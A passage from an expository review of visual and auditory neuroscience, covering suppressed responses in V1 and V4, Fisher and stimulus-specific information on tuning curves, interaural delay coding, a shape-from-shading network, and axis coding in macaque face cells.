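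A neuron can also receive strong visual input without firing. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* (2013) reports recordings from inside V1 neurons, which spiked more sparsely during a natural film than during a drifting grating. The film still gave the neurons dense input, and their voltage followed nearly the same course on each showing, even when they did not spike. A silent neuron may therefore be receiving strong suppression rather than no visual signal. Spikes can reveal this suppression only if the neuron is already firing and can fire less.

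### Neurons with a least exciting image

Karantzas and colleagues looked for this suppression in neurons that keep firing when the animal sees a blank grey screen. They analysed 453 neurons from V1 and 394 from V4, each group from two macaques. In each session, the monkeys held their gaze still while viewing 7,500 to 15,000 different images for 120 milliseconds each. The researchers built digital twins on top of networks already trained to classify images. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose average responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with their twins' predictions.

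They then used the twins to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs and calculated the skewness of those responses. Skewness varied continuously, with no gap between sparse and non-sparse neurons. For convenience, they set the threshold at 2, the skewness of an exponential distribution, and classed neurons below it as non-sparse. These made up 315 of the V1 neurons (71 per cent) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82 per cent). The researchers report that their main findings do not depend on the exact threshold.

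Neurons that fired more to the grey screen tended to have lower skewness. Their typical response to a photograph was also close to their response to the grey screen, so some images raised their firing and others lowered it. For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers looked for the photographs that excited it most and least, and also synthesised an input for each extreme.

A neuron's least activating images had as much in common with one another as its most activating images did. The researchers measured this with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look. The ten most activating images were more alike than random images for 293 of the 315 non-sparse V1 neurons, and the ten least activating images were for 281. In V4, both sets were more alike than random images for all 168 neurons. For example, one set of curved contours, textures or colours might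 excite a V4 neuron, while a different set suppressed it.

A neuron's least exciting image may not reveal anything beyond its preferred stimulus. Neuron C in the earlier three-neuron example also had a raised baseline, and the image that silenced it was the negative of its preferred stimulus, so anyone who knew the preferred stimulus could have worked out the least exciting one. Karantzas and colleagues therefore simulated standard V1 cells for comparison. The least activating images of a simulated simple cell had its preferred orientation, with the stripes shifted, while those of a complex cell had nothing in common. In the recorded V1 neurons, the least activating images shared features with one another but differed from the most activating ones in orientation, stripe width and texture as well as position. The researchers saw no consistent relation between the most and least activating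 images, though they have not yet measured it. On this evidence, a neuron's preferred stimulus does not determine its least exciting one.

Most of these results are predictions from the twins. To check them against real responses, the researchers took the test images that the twin ranked highest and lowest for each neuron and looked up the recorded firing. In non-sparse neurons, the top-ranked image evoked strong firing and the bottom-ranked one evoked firing below baseline. In sparse neurons, only the top-ranked image reliably evoked the predicted response. The response to the bottom-ranked image could fall anywhere in the recorded range, because these neurons responded near baseline to most images and had little room to fire less. The predictions of separately trained networks also matched the twins' predictions for the extreme images. But the researchers did not show the synthesised least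 exciting inputs to the monkeys, whereas Walker and Sinz had shown their most exciting inputs to mice.

Contrast could explain part of the suppression. The researchers gave all the images the same total contrast within the receptive field, so the least activating ones were not simply fainter. But images with equal total contrast can still drive a nonlinear neuron's inputs to different degrees, and the researchers do not rule out that this affected the results, especially for the least activating images.

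### How much do the two extremes explain?

If a neuron's responses range between those to its most and least activating images, an image's similarity to each of those two should predict the response. Karantzas and colleagues tested this in V4 with about 200,000 computer-generated scenes. For each neuron, they used DreamSim to measure every scene's similarity to the most activating scene and the least activating one, then fitted the predicted response with a weighted sum of the two similarities. This explained on average 23 per cent of the variance in non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent in sparse ones. When random images replaced the two extremes, it explained 4 and 2 per cent respectively.

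In non-sparse neurons, replacing either the most or the least activating image with a random one made the predictions worse. Only replacing the most activating image had this effect in sparse neurons. A non-sparse neuron's preferred stimulus is therefore one end of a range. Suppose such a neuron fires 20 spikes a second to a grey screen, 45 to a curve and 5 to a texture. Calling it a "curve cell" leaves out both its resting rate and the texture that suppresses it.

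Similarity to the two extremes leaves 77 per cent of the variance in the non-sparse neurons' responses unexplained. Trial-to-trial noise cannot account for this, because the responses came from the twin, which always produces the same response to the same image. Part of the reason may be that DreamSim does not measure the kind of similarity that affects V4 responses. Although the V1 twins were more accurate, the similarities explained even less in V1, probably because DreamSim poorly represents simple features such as edges. For now, the two extremes summarise a neuron's responses better than the preferred stimulus alone, but still only roughly.

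The 13 per cent for sparse neurons is compatible with the usual view that a sparse neuron's preferred stimulus describes it fairly well. Suppose a detector fires at one fixed rate to the 2 per cent of images most similar to its preferred stimulus, and is silent otherwise. The preferred stimulus and the cut-off describe this detector completely. Yet if the similarities follow a normal distribution, a straight-line fit to its responses explains only about 12 per cent of the variance, because the line cannot follow the sudden jump. The low score does not prove the usual view, since a neuron that responded to several unrelated kinds of image could also score poorly.

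The share of neurons in each group is also uncertain. Nearly half of the recorded V4 neurons had twins that failed the accuracy test. If all of those neurons were sparse, the non-sparse share of V4 would fall from 82 to 43 per cent. This is an extreme case, because the twins' accuracy was only weakly related to skewness. The classification of individual neurons is rough too, because the skewness of predicted responses and the skewness of recorded responses correlated at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4.

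Neurons that the electrodes missed could matter more in V1. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, and in this study neurons with low baselines were more often sparse. If recordings cover only 40 per cent of V1, as Olshausen estimates, and every missed neuron is sparse, then 28 per cent of V1 neurons would be non-sparse instead of 71. The viewing conditions may also have raised the estimate of non-sparse neurons, because Karantzas and colleagues flashed images at monkeys that were holding their gaze still. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) reports that V1 neurons responded more strongly, and to fewer parts of an image, when animals explored it with their eyes than when it was flashed in front of them.

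The pattern also appears in mice. Using silicon probes in eight mice, the same researchers found many non-sparse neurons in V1 and two neighbouring visual areas, again with coherent images at both ends of each neuron's response range. In both species, images that strongly excited or suppressed one neuron were unusually likely to excite or suppress others. An image that suppresses one neuron may therefore be close to another's preferred stimulus, so the first neuron's firing often drops while the second fires strongly.

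## Does a neuron convey most at its peak or on the slopes of its tuning curve?

Most natural images evoke much less than a neuron's maximum response. These weaker responses can convey more than the strongest ones about which of two similar stimuli is present. A smooth tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a small change in the stimulus there hardly changes the firing rate.

Take an invented V1 cell whose firing rate, in spikes per second, depends on the angle $\theta$ between a bar and the cell's preferred orientation:

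$$f(\theta) = 50\, e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = 20^\circ .$$

Turning the bar from 0 to 5 degrees lowers the rate from 50 to 48.5, while turning it from 26 to 31 degrees lowers the rate from 21.5 to 15.

The cell's spike count also varies from one showing of the same bar to the next. Theorists often model this noise with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the count equals its mean. Under this model, the count over one second has a standard deviation of about 7 at the peak and about 4 on the flank. The change of 1.5 spikes at the peak is much smaller than the standard deviation there, while the change of 6.5 on the flank is larger than the standard deviation there.

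### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely a neuron's responses can locate a stimulus among its close neighbours. If $p(n \mid \theta)$ is the probability of counting $n$ spikes, it is the average of the squared rate at which $\log p(n \mid \theta)$ changes with $\theta$. For Poisson spiking over $T$ seconds, the mean count is $Tf$, and

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} \log p(n \mid \theta) = \frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)}\,\bigl(n - T f(\theta)\bigr).$$

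The average of $(n - Tf)^2$ is the variance, $Tf$, so

$$J(\theta) = T\,\frac{f'(\theta)^2}{f(\theta)} .$$

A steep slope increases the Fisher information $J$, and a high firing rate reduces it by adding noise. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, note that Fisher information limits precision through the Cramér-Rao bound, under which no unbiased estimate of $\theta$ can have a standard deviation below $1/\sqrt{J}$.

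For the invented cell, $f' = -\theta f/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$J(\theta) = T\,\frac{50\,\theta^2}{\sigma^4}\, e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This is zero at the peak and greatest at $\theta = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about 28 degrees to either side.

| Angle from the preferred orientation | Firing rate (spikes/s) | Slope (spikes/s per degree) | Finest resolution in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50 | 0 | none |
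| 10° | 44 | 1.1 | 6.0° |
| 20° | 30 | 1.5 | 3.6° |
| 28° | 18 | 1.3 | 3.3° |
| 40° | 6.8 | 0.7 | 3.8° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8.9° |

The curve is steepest at 20 degrees, but the cell resolves orientation best at 28, where there is less noise. The cell fires less than a sixth as much at 40 degrees as at 10, yet it resolves orientation better at 40. This advantage depends partly on the cell being silent when nothing drives it. A constant background of 5 spikes a second would shift the best angle from 28 to about 26 degrees and cut the information at 40 degrees by over 40 per cent.

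The resolution in the table applies only to small changes. The cell fires at the same rate for a bar tilted 28 degrees to the left and one tilted 28 degrees to the right, so other neurons are needed to distinguish them. Suppose 18 such cells cover all orientations at intervals of 10 degrees. If their noise is independent, their Fisher information adds up, and together they could resolve about 1.3 degrees in a second. When the bar matches one cell's preferred orientation, that cell and its two nearest neighbours fire 55 per cent of all the spikes but contribute only 9 per cent of the information.

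Solla (2006), in *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*, explains that narrower tuning curves, which have steeper slopes, make a population more precise only if its neurons encode a single property. Each responding neuron's information varies as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the tuning curves, but with $D$ properties the number of responding neurons varies as $\sigma^D$. The total information therefore varies as $\sigma^{D-2}$. Narrowing the curves increases precision when $D$ is 1, makes no difference when it is 2, and reduces precision when it is 3 or more.

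### Identifying a stimulus among many

Fisher information covers only comparisons between close neighbours. Often the brain has no such shortlist, and has to work out which of many possible stimuli is present. For this case, Butts and Goldman used a measure called stimulus-specific information. It starts from entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. A response $r$ is informative if it leaves less uncertainty about the stimulus than there was before:

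$$i(r) = H(\Theta) - H(\Theta \mid r).$$

The stimulus-specific information of $\theta$ is the average of this reduction over the responses that $\theta$ evokes:

$$\mathrm{SSI}(\theta) = \sum_r p(r \mid \theta)\, i(r).$$

If eight orientations are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one was shown is 3 bits. A response that narrows them to two equally likely orientations leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides 2 bits of information. If an orientation evokes that response half the time and otherwise evokes one that provides no information, its stimulus-specific information is the average of 2 and 0, or 1 bit. The best-encoded stimulus is the one with the highest stimulus-specific information.

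Butts and Goldman calculated this for a model neuron with a bell-shaped curve and $\sigma = 30$ degrees. They first set the noise low, with a standard deviation at the peak of 5 per cent of the maximum rate. The best-encoded stimuli were 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to the steepest parts of the curve. The calculation also gave a smaller local maximum at the peak itself, which Fisher information would not predict.

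They then made the noise four times as strong, and the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak. An intermediate rate could now come from a weaker stimulus when noise raised the firing, or from a stronger one when noise lowered it. A rate at or above the top of the curve is unlikely to come from a stimulus far from the peak. Low rates convey little at either noise level, because many stimuli outside the tuned range can produce them.

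Real neurons fall on both sides of this transition, depending on their noise. Crickets have four neurons that respond to wind direction, with broad tuning curves whose peaks are 90 degrees apart. At the noise level physiologists had measured, each neuron best encoded winds 67 degrees from its preferred direction. With three times the noise, as might occur in less ideal wind, each neuron best encoded its preferred direction.

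Butts and Goldman considered a V1 cell with the average properties of a recorded population, including 39 spikes at the peak of its tuning curve. This cell was in the noisy regime and best encoded its preferred orientation. A cell with three times the firing rate best encoded orientations on its slopes, though the peak was nearly as good. The higher rate matters because the standard deviation of a Poisson count with mean $n$ is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 16 per cent of 39 but 9 per cent of 117.

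In ordinary viewing the noise may matter even more. The eyes usually rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, so a cell firing at 50 spikes a second produces only 12 or 13 spikes in that time. Contrast and texture also change from one spot to the next, and any response to those changes acts as noise for an observer judging only orientation.

This partly supports the case for the peak and Barlow's view that a high firing rate signals certainty. If an observer has one noisy V1 cell and no idea which orientation to expect, the cell's strongest responses are the most useful. But the calculation assumes that orientation is the only thing to identify and that all orientations are equally likely. It does not include the false alarms that unrelated natural images could cause. It also measures the information available in the spikes, and the brain may not use all of it.

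### Population size and the task

Because a neuron in the brain is never the only source of information, Butts and Goldman calculated what one cricket neuron adds by subtracting the information from the other three from the information from all four. At the measured noise level, the neuron added most on its slopes. At three times the noise, it added most where its curve crossed its neighbours' curves, and at five times, it added most at its peak. On its own, the same neuron already conveyed most at its peak at three times the noise. The other neurons average out some of the noise, which favours the slopes.

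In a large population, a neuron therefore tends to convey most on the slopes of its tuning curve. The V1 result for a single cell may not hold for a cell among thousands. However, neurons often share noise, and pooling their responses cannot remove the shared noise. Yarrow and Seriès confirmed that as a population of model neurons grows, the best-encoded stimulus approaches the one Fisher information predicts, and that this takes a larger population when the neurons are noisier. They varied the noise by changing how long the neurons had to respond.

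They also studied neurons whose firing rises with the stimulus and then levels off, as often happens with brightness, loudness or pressure on the skin. Many stimuli drive such a neuron almost equally hard, so a strong response does not single out any of them. A single noisy neuron of this kind can even encode best the stimuli that drive it least. This happens when strongly driving stimuli cover more of the range than weakly driving ones, because a low spike count then rules out more possibilities. In populations of around 100 such neurons with about a tenth of a second to respond, the best-encoded stimuli were already close to the slope.

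Yarrow and Seriès also found that when a neuron with a peaked tuning curve is near the transition between the two regimes, its best-encoded stimulus shifts towards the more common stimuli.

Noise matters much less when there are only two possible stimuli. When Butts and Goldman made the two 6 degrees apart, a task they call fine discrimination, their model neuron conveyed most with both on a slope, even at sixteen times the low noise level. When the two were opposite directions, which they call coarse discrimination, the neuron conveyed most with one of them at its peak, because the other then evoked only background firing.

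Yarrow and Seriès found that the most useful part of the curve changes from the slopes to the peak once the two stimuli differ by more than roughly the width of the curve's flank, which they define as the curve's height divided by its steepest slope. For the invented V1 cell, this width is 50 divided by 1.5, or about 33 degrees. The cell's peak would therefore be most useful for telling a vertical bar from a horizontal one, which are 90 degrees apart, and its slopes for telling apart two bars that differ by 5 degrees.

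### Fine and coarse judgements of motion

Researchers have looked for this difference in the middle temporal area (MT) of macaques, where most neurons respond to the direction of motion. The monkeys watch a field of dots, some of which move together while the rest move at random, and report the shared direction.

In *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) showed that a single rule for reading out MT could produce both patterns. The rule scores each direction by how likely it makes the observed spikes. If neuron $i$ fires $n_i$ spikes and has tuning curve $f_i$, the score is

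$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i n_i \log f_i(\theta),$$

provided that the neurons' curves cover all directions evenly. For curves of the shape found in MT, $\log f_i$ is a cosine centred on the neuron's preferred direction $\theta_i$, plus a constant. To choose between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the observer subtracts one score from the other, which gives each spike from neuron $i$ a weight proportional to

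$$\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_i) - \cos(\theta_2 - \theta_i) = 2 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{2}\right) \sin(\theta_i - m),$$

where $m$ is the direction halfway between the two.

If the alternatives are opposite, the neurons that prefer them are 90 degrees from $m$. These neurons have the largest weights and fire most, so they dominate the decision. If the alternatives are 12 degrees apart, the neurons that prefer them are only 6 degrees from $m$, and their weights are about a tenth of the largest. Neurons 90 degrees away still have the largest weights but fire little. Neurons in between contribute most, and in this model a neuron's average contribution is almost exactly proportional to the slope of its tuning curve at $m$. The brain could therefore use the same rule for both tasks, without having to switch from peaks to slopes.

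Recordings are broadly consistent with this. Jazayeri and Movshon cite a 2005 experiment by Purushothaman and Bradley, in which monkeys made fine judgements of direction. The monkeys' choices depended more on neurons whose preferred directions were well away from both alternatives than on neurons that preferred the alternatives. In the coarse task, where the two directions are opposite, monkeys seem to rely most on neurons that prefer one of them. Neurons tuned to the expected direction also matter most when a monkey only has to detect whether the dots are moving that way.

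The coarse task makes it easy to overestimate the peak's importance. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) matched the motion to each neuron they recorded, so that one of the two alternatives was its preferred direction. This is a good way to compare a neuron's sensitivity with the monkey's, but it cannot measure what the same neuron contributes when the directions fall on its slopes.

Much of the evidence that monkeys use particular neurons comes from showing them the same weak motion repeatedly. If a neuron fires slightly more on trials when the monkey chooses the neuron's preferred direction, the monkey may be using that neuron's spikes. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* reports that this link was modest for any one MT neuron but common across the population, which suggests that the decision pools many neurons. Butts and Goldman cite one estimate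 of only four neurons for choosing between opposite directions, and other estimates of more than 20 or 100.

A neuron's activity can correlate with a choice without influencing it. The neuron may share noise with neurons that did influence the choice, or signals about the decision may travel back to MT. Zhao, Yates and colleagues call the meaning of such activity "quite ambiguous" in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* (2020). In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023), Levi, Zhao and colleagues changed which period of the motion the monkeys relied on. Some of the resulting changes in MT activity fitted neither a more useful encoding of the motion nor the readout of its direction. The contrast between fine and coarse tasks is therefore good evidence about which neurons' activity varies with a decision, but weaker evidence about which neurons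 cause it.

### Neurons that prefer impossible delays

In hearing, many neurons respond most strongly to stimuli that never occur naturally. A sound from the left reaches the left ear before the right, and the brain uses this delay to locate the sound. The largest possible delay depends on the size of the head. *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons mitigates their predisposition* puts it at about 750 microseconds (millionths of a second) in humans and 130 in gerbils.

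*Microseconds Matter* describes a circuit that Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 for measuring the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres of different lengths to a row of neurons. Each neuron fires most when the two signals reach it together, which happens when the extra travel time from one ear offsets the delay in the sound. Each therefore has a best delay, and the most active neuron in the row indicates where the sound came from. This is a pure preferred-stimulus code, and it requires the neurons' best delays to cover the range of delays that the animal's head can produce.

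In many mammals they do not. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, compared recordings from five species. For low-pitched sounds, most best delays were longer than the largest delay the animal's head could produce:

| Species | Largest natural delay (microseconds) | Low-frequency limit | Best delays outside the natural range |
|---|---|---|---|
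| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 Hz | 86% |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 Hz | 82% |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 Hz | 73% |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 Hz | 73% |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 Hz | 65% |

The shares depend on how accurately the natural range is measured. The 2001 work on guinea pigs that made these neurons prominent put the limit at about 150 microseconds, roughly half the later figure. Harper and colleagues add that nearby sounds, or several sounds at once, may produce larger delays than standard measurements show. Some of the delays considered impossible may therefore occur naturally.

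A neuron whose best delay lies outside the natural range can be more useful than one whose best delay lies within it. For example, two guinea pig neurons might respond to a 300 Hz tone with firing rates that vary between 0 and 50 spikes a second as a cosine of the delay. The first has a best delay of zero. As the sound moves from a delay of 300 microseconds on one side to 300 on the other, this neuron's rate goes from 46 to 50 and back to 46. The rate barely changes, and it is the same for equal delays on the left and right. The second neuron has a best delay of 400 microseconds, beyond the animal's range. Its rate climbs steadily from 31 to nearly 50 as the sound makes the same movement, because all the natural delays lie on one slope of its tuning curve.

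Harper and McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, asked which best delays would let a population encode the natural range most accurately. For small heads or low frequencies, the best arrangement tended towards two groups of neurons, one for each side, with best delays outside the range. For large heads or high frequencies, where the curves are narrow compared with the range, it was an even spread of best delays within the range. Barn owls, which use high frequencies, have such a spread, much as Jeffress imagined. For humans, the best arrangement in the model was two or more distinct groups below 400 Hz and an even spread above. The later comparison supported this dependence on frequency. In macaques, best delays were clearly uneven at low frequencies but not detectably uneven above about 1,000 Hz.

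Researchers disagree about how the brain reads these neurons. Some propose that it adds up the activity on each side of the brain and compares the two totals, ignoring each neuron's best delay. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, object that this discards too much information. Most of the cat's neurons have best delays within the natural range, so their firing does not keep rising as a sound moves to one side, and including them makes the totals less reliable.

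Goodman and colleagues tested the alternatives on simulated populations of up to 480 neurons, with tuning based on recordings from guinea pigs and cats. One decoder compared the two totals. Another compared the whole pattern of activity with the average pattern for each delay, and so used the differences between neurons. With guinea pig tuning and noise in a narrow band of low frequencies, the two decoders did about equally well. When the noise covered a wide range of frequencies, the pattern decoder's error was about half as large, and its advantage was greater with cat tuning. Changing the mix of frequencies also made the decoder that used the totals place sounds too close to the centre.

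The pattern decoder still worked when it received activity from only one side of the brain. This fits experiments in which damage to one side mainly impairs the ability to locate sounds on the opposite side. A decoder that compares the two sides' total activity should instead make errors for sounds on both sides after such damage. Both decoders can use a neuron whose best delay cannot occur naturally, but Jeffress's code cannot, because it takes the most active neuron's preferred delay as the answer.

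## Can a preferred stimulus suggest the wrong function?

In an artificial network, unlike in the brain, researchers can check a theory of what a unit does against a known answer, because they choose the task and can inspect every connection. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to judge the shape of surfaces. After training, many of its units resembled the V1 cells that physiologists commonly called edge or bar detectors.

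### Edge detectors that measure curvature

At any point on a smooth surface, the curvature is greatest in one direction and least in the perpendicular direction. On the side of a tin can, it is greatest around the can and zero along its length. The network had to estimate both curvatures and their directions from the shading in an image, wherever the light came from.

In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) trained their neural network on 2,000 generated images of smooth, matte surfaces that differed in curvature, position and lighting. The network's 122 input units had round receptive fields with opposing surrounds, like those of cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. These units fed 27 "hidden" units in a middle layer, which fed 24 output units, each tuned to a particular direction and sign of curvature. The connections started with small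 random strengths. After each image, a learning algorithm adjusted them slightly to bring the outputs closer to the correct values. After about 40,000 presentations, the average correlation between the outputs and the correct values was 0.9.

Most of the hidden units had developed oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells. Sejnowski and Lehky also tested the output units with bars of light. These units preferred certain orientations, responded evenly across their receptive fields and responded less to long bars, as some complex cells do. A physiologist who recorded from this network would probably have reported edge and bar detectors, even though the training images contained no sharp edges.

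An invented example shows how this can happen. A unit adds up eight pixels in a row, with weights of −1 for the left four and +1 for the right four. Each pixel can range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The unit responds most strongly to a sharp edge from black to white, with a response of 8. On a gently curved matte surface, brightness changes gradually, because it depends on the angle between the surface and the light. A change from −0.2 to 0.2 across the eight pixels evokes a response of only 0.9. If the surface curves twice as much under the same light, the change is about twice as steep and the response is 1.8. The responses useful for the network's task all lie in this range, far below the response to an edge. Lighting also affects how steep the change is, so the network has to combine several units to work out the curvature.

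Lehky and Sejnowski inferred what each hidden unit did from its outgoing connections. Some units mainly influenced output units tuned to one direction of greatest curvature, and so supplied information about that direction. Others distinguished bulges from hollows, largely regardless of direction. A few units with round receptive fields distinguished the larger of the two curvatures from the smaller. Lehky and Sejnowski called a neuron's connections to later neurons its "projective field", by analogy with its receptive field. Two units could both have oriented receptive fields and still do different jobs because their projective fields differed. Some hidden units developed no clear pattern of connections, and removing them did not affect the network's performance.

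The network shows that an oriented receptive field is poor evidence for edge detection. Berkes and Wiskott's model units, which resembled complex cells, came from yet another training goal, to produce outputs that change slowly. But the network does not show that V1 cells measure curvature. It handled only one small patch of surface at a time, and Sejnowski and Lehky assumed that the light came from above and that the surface curved the same way in both directions. They also note that people can judge curvature only approximately from local shading, and use other cues such as outlines.

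Projective fields are also harder to interpret in a brain than in the network. A hidden unit's outgoing connections reveal its function because Sejnowski and Lehky chose what each output unit would represent. A V1 cell's connections lead to neurons whose functions are uncertain. To find out what the cell contributes, researchers would have to follow the signals further, perhaps as far as an eye movement or a choice.

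### Faces as positions along an axis

The label "face cell" seems much safer than "edge detector", since few other objects look like faces. Macaque IT contains several face patches, clusters of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) report that the middle face patch consists almost entirely of face-selective cells.

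When Freiwald and colleagues varied the geometry of facial features, they found that the cells' tuning was most often ramp-shaped. Firing rose steadily from one extreme of a feature to the other. If each cell instead stored a template of a face and fired more the better an image matched it, its firing would peak at the template and fall off in every direction.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, turned this into a general description of face cells. They represented each face as a point in a 50-dimensional space. According to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, half of the dimensions described appearance (texture and shading) and the other half described shape, such as the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reports that Chang and Tsao showed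 2,000 faces to two macaques and recorded from 205 neurons.

They found that a simple formula, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* also uses, described the cells' responses:

$$r = c \cdot f + c_0 .$$

Here $f$ is the list of the face's 50 features, $c$ is a list of weights and $c_0$ is a constant. This is the linear neuron described earlier, with facial features in place of pixels. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, a direction in face space. Firing rises steadily along this axis and stays the same when a face changes at right angles to it. For example, if a cell's axis combines nose width and eye size, changing the lips doesn't affect its firing.

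Chang and Tsao tested this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but lay at the same position along a cell's axis. The cell responded identically to them. A cell with a stored template should have responded more to the faces that resembled it.

The face that drives such a cell hardest can be a misleading guide to what the cell responds to. Suppose that the 50 features vary independently and by equal amounts, following normal distributions. Among 2,000 random faces, the most effective one will lie about 3.4 standard deviations along the cell's axis. It will also differ from the average face in the 49 directions at right angles to the axis, typically by one standard deviation in each. Its squared distance from the average face is therefore about

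$$3.4^2 + 49 \approx 61,$$

and the axis accounts for only 12 of that, or 19 per cent. About four fifths of what makes this face distinctive has no effect on the cell. Someone who described the face in detail would mostly be describing irrelevant features.

Synthesising a face avoids this problem. If the search keeps the distance from the average face fixed, the best face lies exactly on the axis and differs from the average only in features that affect the cell. But it is still an extreme point on that axis rather than a stored face. A stronger caricature of it should evoke a higher response, until the cell reaches its limit.

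Under Barlow's fifth dogma, a face cell's middling responses would be weaker evidence that its preferred face is present. With axis coding, the cell's firing rate gives the face's position along the axis, and this is equally informative whether the position is high, low or in the middle. If 50 noiseless cells had independent axes, their rates would give 50 equations for the 50 features, enough to recover the face. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the recorded cells' responses.

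Chang and Tsao say their results refute the assumption that face cells encode specific identities. In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) call the idea of one neuron per face a "straw man". They point out that physiologists had long known that face cells respond to many faces to different degrees, and had already proposed that populations of cells encode identity. This is a fair objection to the paper's claim to novelty, but it is not evidence against ramp-shaped tuning.

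A cell's axis may depend on only part of the face. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between different macaques in realistic images. Most cells were tuned to individual features and showed little selectivity for particular combinations. This would be expected if the cells summed separate features rather than matched a template of a whole face.

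Axis coding extends beyond faces and beyond primates. Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025), in *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, showed 1,593 images of objects, animals and faces to tree shrews, small mammals closely related to primates. In all six brain areas they recorded, firing rose along each cell's preferred axis and was flat along the main direction at right angles to it. The flatness is better evidence for axis coding than the rise, because fitting an axis to a cell's responses largely guarantees a rise, while a template cell would have shown a hump along the direction that was flat. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that V4 neurons excited by one feature and suppressed by another may follow a similar principle.

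### Do face cells respond only to faces?

Chang and Tsao's axes describe differences between faces, but they don't show whether the cells have any special connection with faces or respond to a face as they would to any other object. Researchers had little evidence on this because they had studied face cells almost exclusively with faces.

*The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023) reported recordings from in and around macaque face patches as the animals viewed hundreds of objects. The researchers could predict how strongly each cell preferred faces from its graded responses to non-face objects. These responses also contained information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

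Colour and simple shape could not explain how the cells' responses to faces related to their responses to other objects. Features from deep networks trained to recognise general objects could explain this relationship, and did so better than features from networks trained to classify faces. Vinken and colleagues conclude that a face cell has a preferred direction in a space that contains all objects, and that faces happen to lie far along it. They criticise concentrating on the most effective stimulus. On their account, the term "face cell" correctly identifies what drives the cell hardest but suggests the wrong explanation for it.

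Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used the method of evolving images described earlier to find images that strongly activated face neurons, but people rated these images low in "faceness". Face neurons also respond somewhat to clocks, fruit and single eyes, so the features that drive them may be common in faces without making up a whole face.

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* separates the two in another way, using photographs of objects in which people tend to see faces. People rated 200 such images, and matched control images of objects, from 0 (no visible face) to 10 (an obvious one). The researchers picked the ten illusory faces with the lowest ratings and the ten control images with the highest, so that both groups averaged about 3. If face cells encode how much an object looks like a face, they should have responded equally to both groups.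 They responded about 0.15 standard deviations more to the illusory faces. The researchers find this small difference hard to interpret, but the cells' responses evidently do not simply follow people's judgements.

Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that face cells responded where no face was visible. They implanted electrode arrays in the middle face patches of two macaques. With isolated images, the cells behaved like typical face cells, firing about four times as much to faces as to other objects and only weakly to bodies.

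Arcaro and colleagues then showed large natural scenes, shifting each one between presentations so that different parts of it fell in the cells' small receptive fields. As expected, the cells responded most to faces. But they also responded where an object hid a person's face, and to people with masks, baskets or paper bags over their heads. When the researchers put the same non-face object in a scene twice, once above a body and once elsewhere, the cells responded more to the one above the body.

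A separate excitatory region just below the receptive field could have explained this, if it responded to bodies. To test for one, the researchers showed headless bodies at different angles and positions. The cells responded most when their receptive fields covered the place where the head should have been, even if the body was lying sideways. They also responded to the feet of headless bodies, which suggests that the end of a body may be enough of a cue.

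Adding a body did not change responses when a face was clearly visible, but it increased responses to face outlines, face-shaped patches of noise and non-face objects. Responses to visible faces exceeded those to the rest of the scene after 92 milliseconds in one monkey and 97 in the other. Responses to hidden faces took longer to do so, at 119 and 139 milliseconds.

These results partly support the label, because the cells seem to signal that a face is likely to be present, even if none is visible. This resembles Olshausen's proposal that the cortex infers the contents of a scene from ambiguous images. But an experimenter could not have discovered what the cells signal from their preferred stimulus. Isolated faces drove the cells very well and isolated bodies hardly at all, so the standard tests gave no reason to expect a body to matter.

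### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

There is also evidence that face patches have a special role in seeing faces. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of face patches distorted how faces looked, but not how other objects looked. This is more direct evidence about function than any recording, because the experimenters changed the activity and observed the effect. People are best at telling facial features apart when they see them in a whole, upright face. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the brain first detects a face and only then analyses its details.

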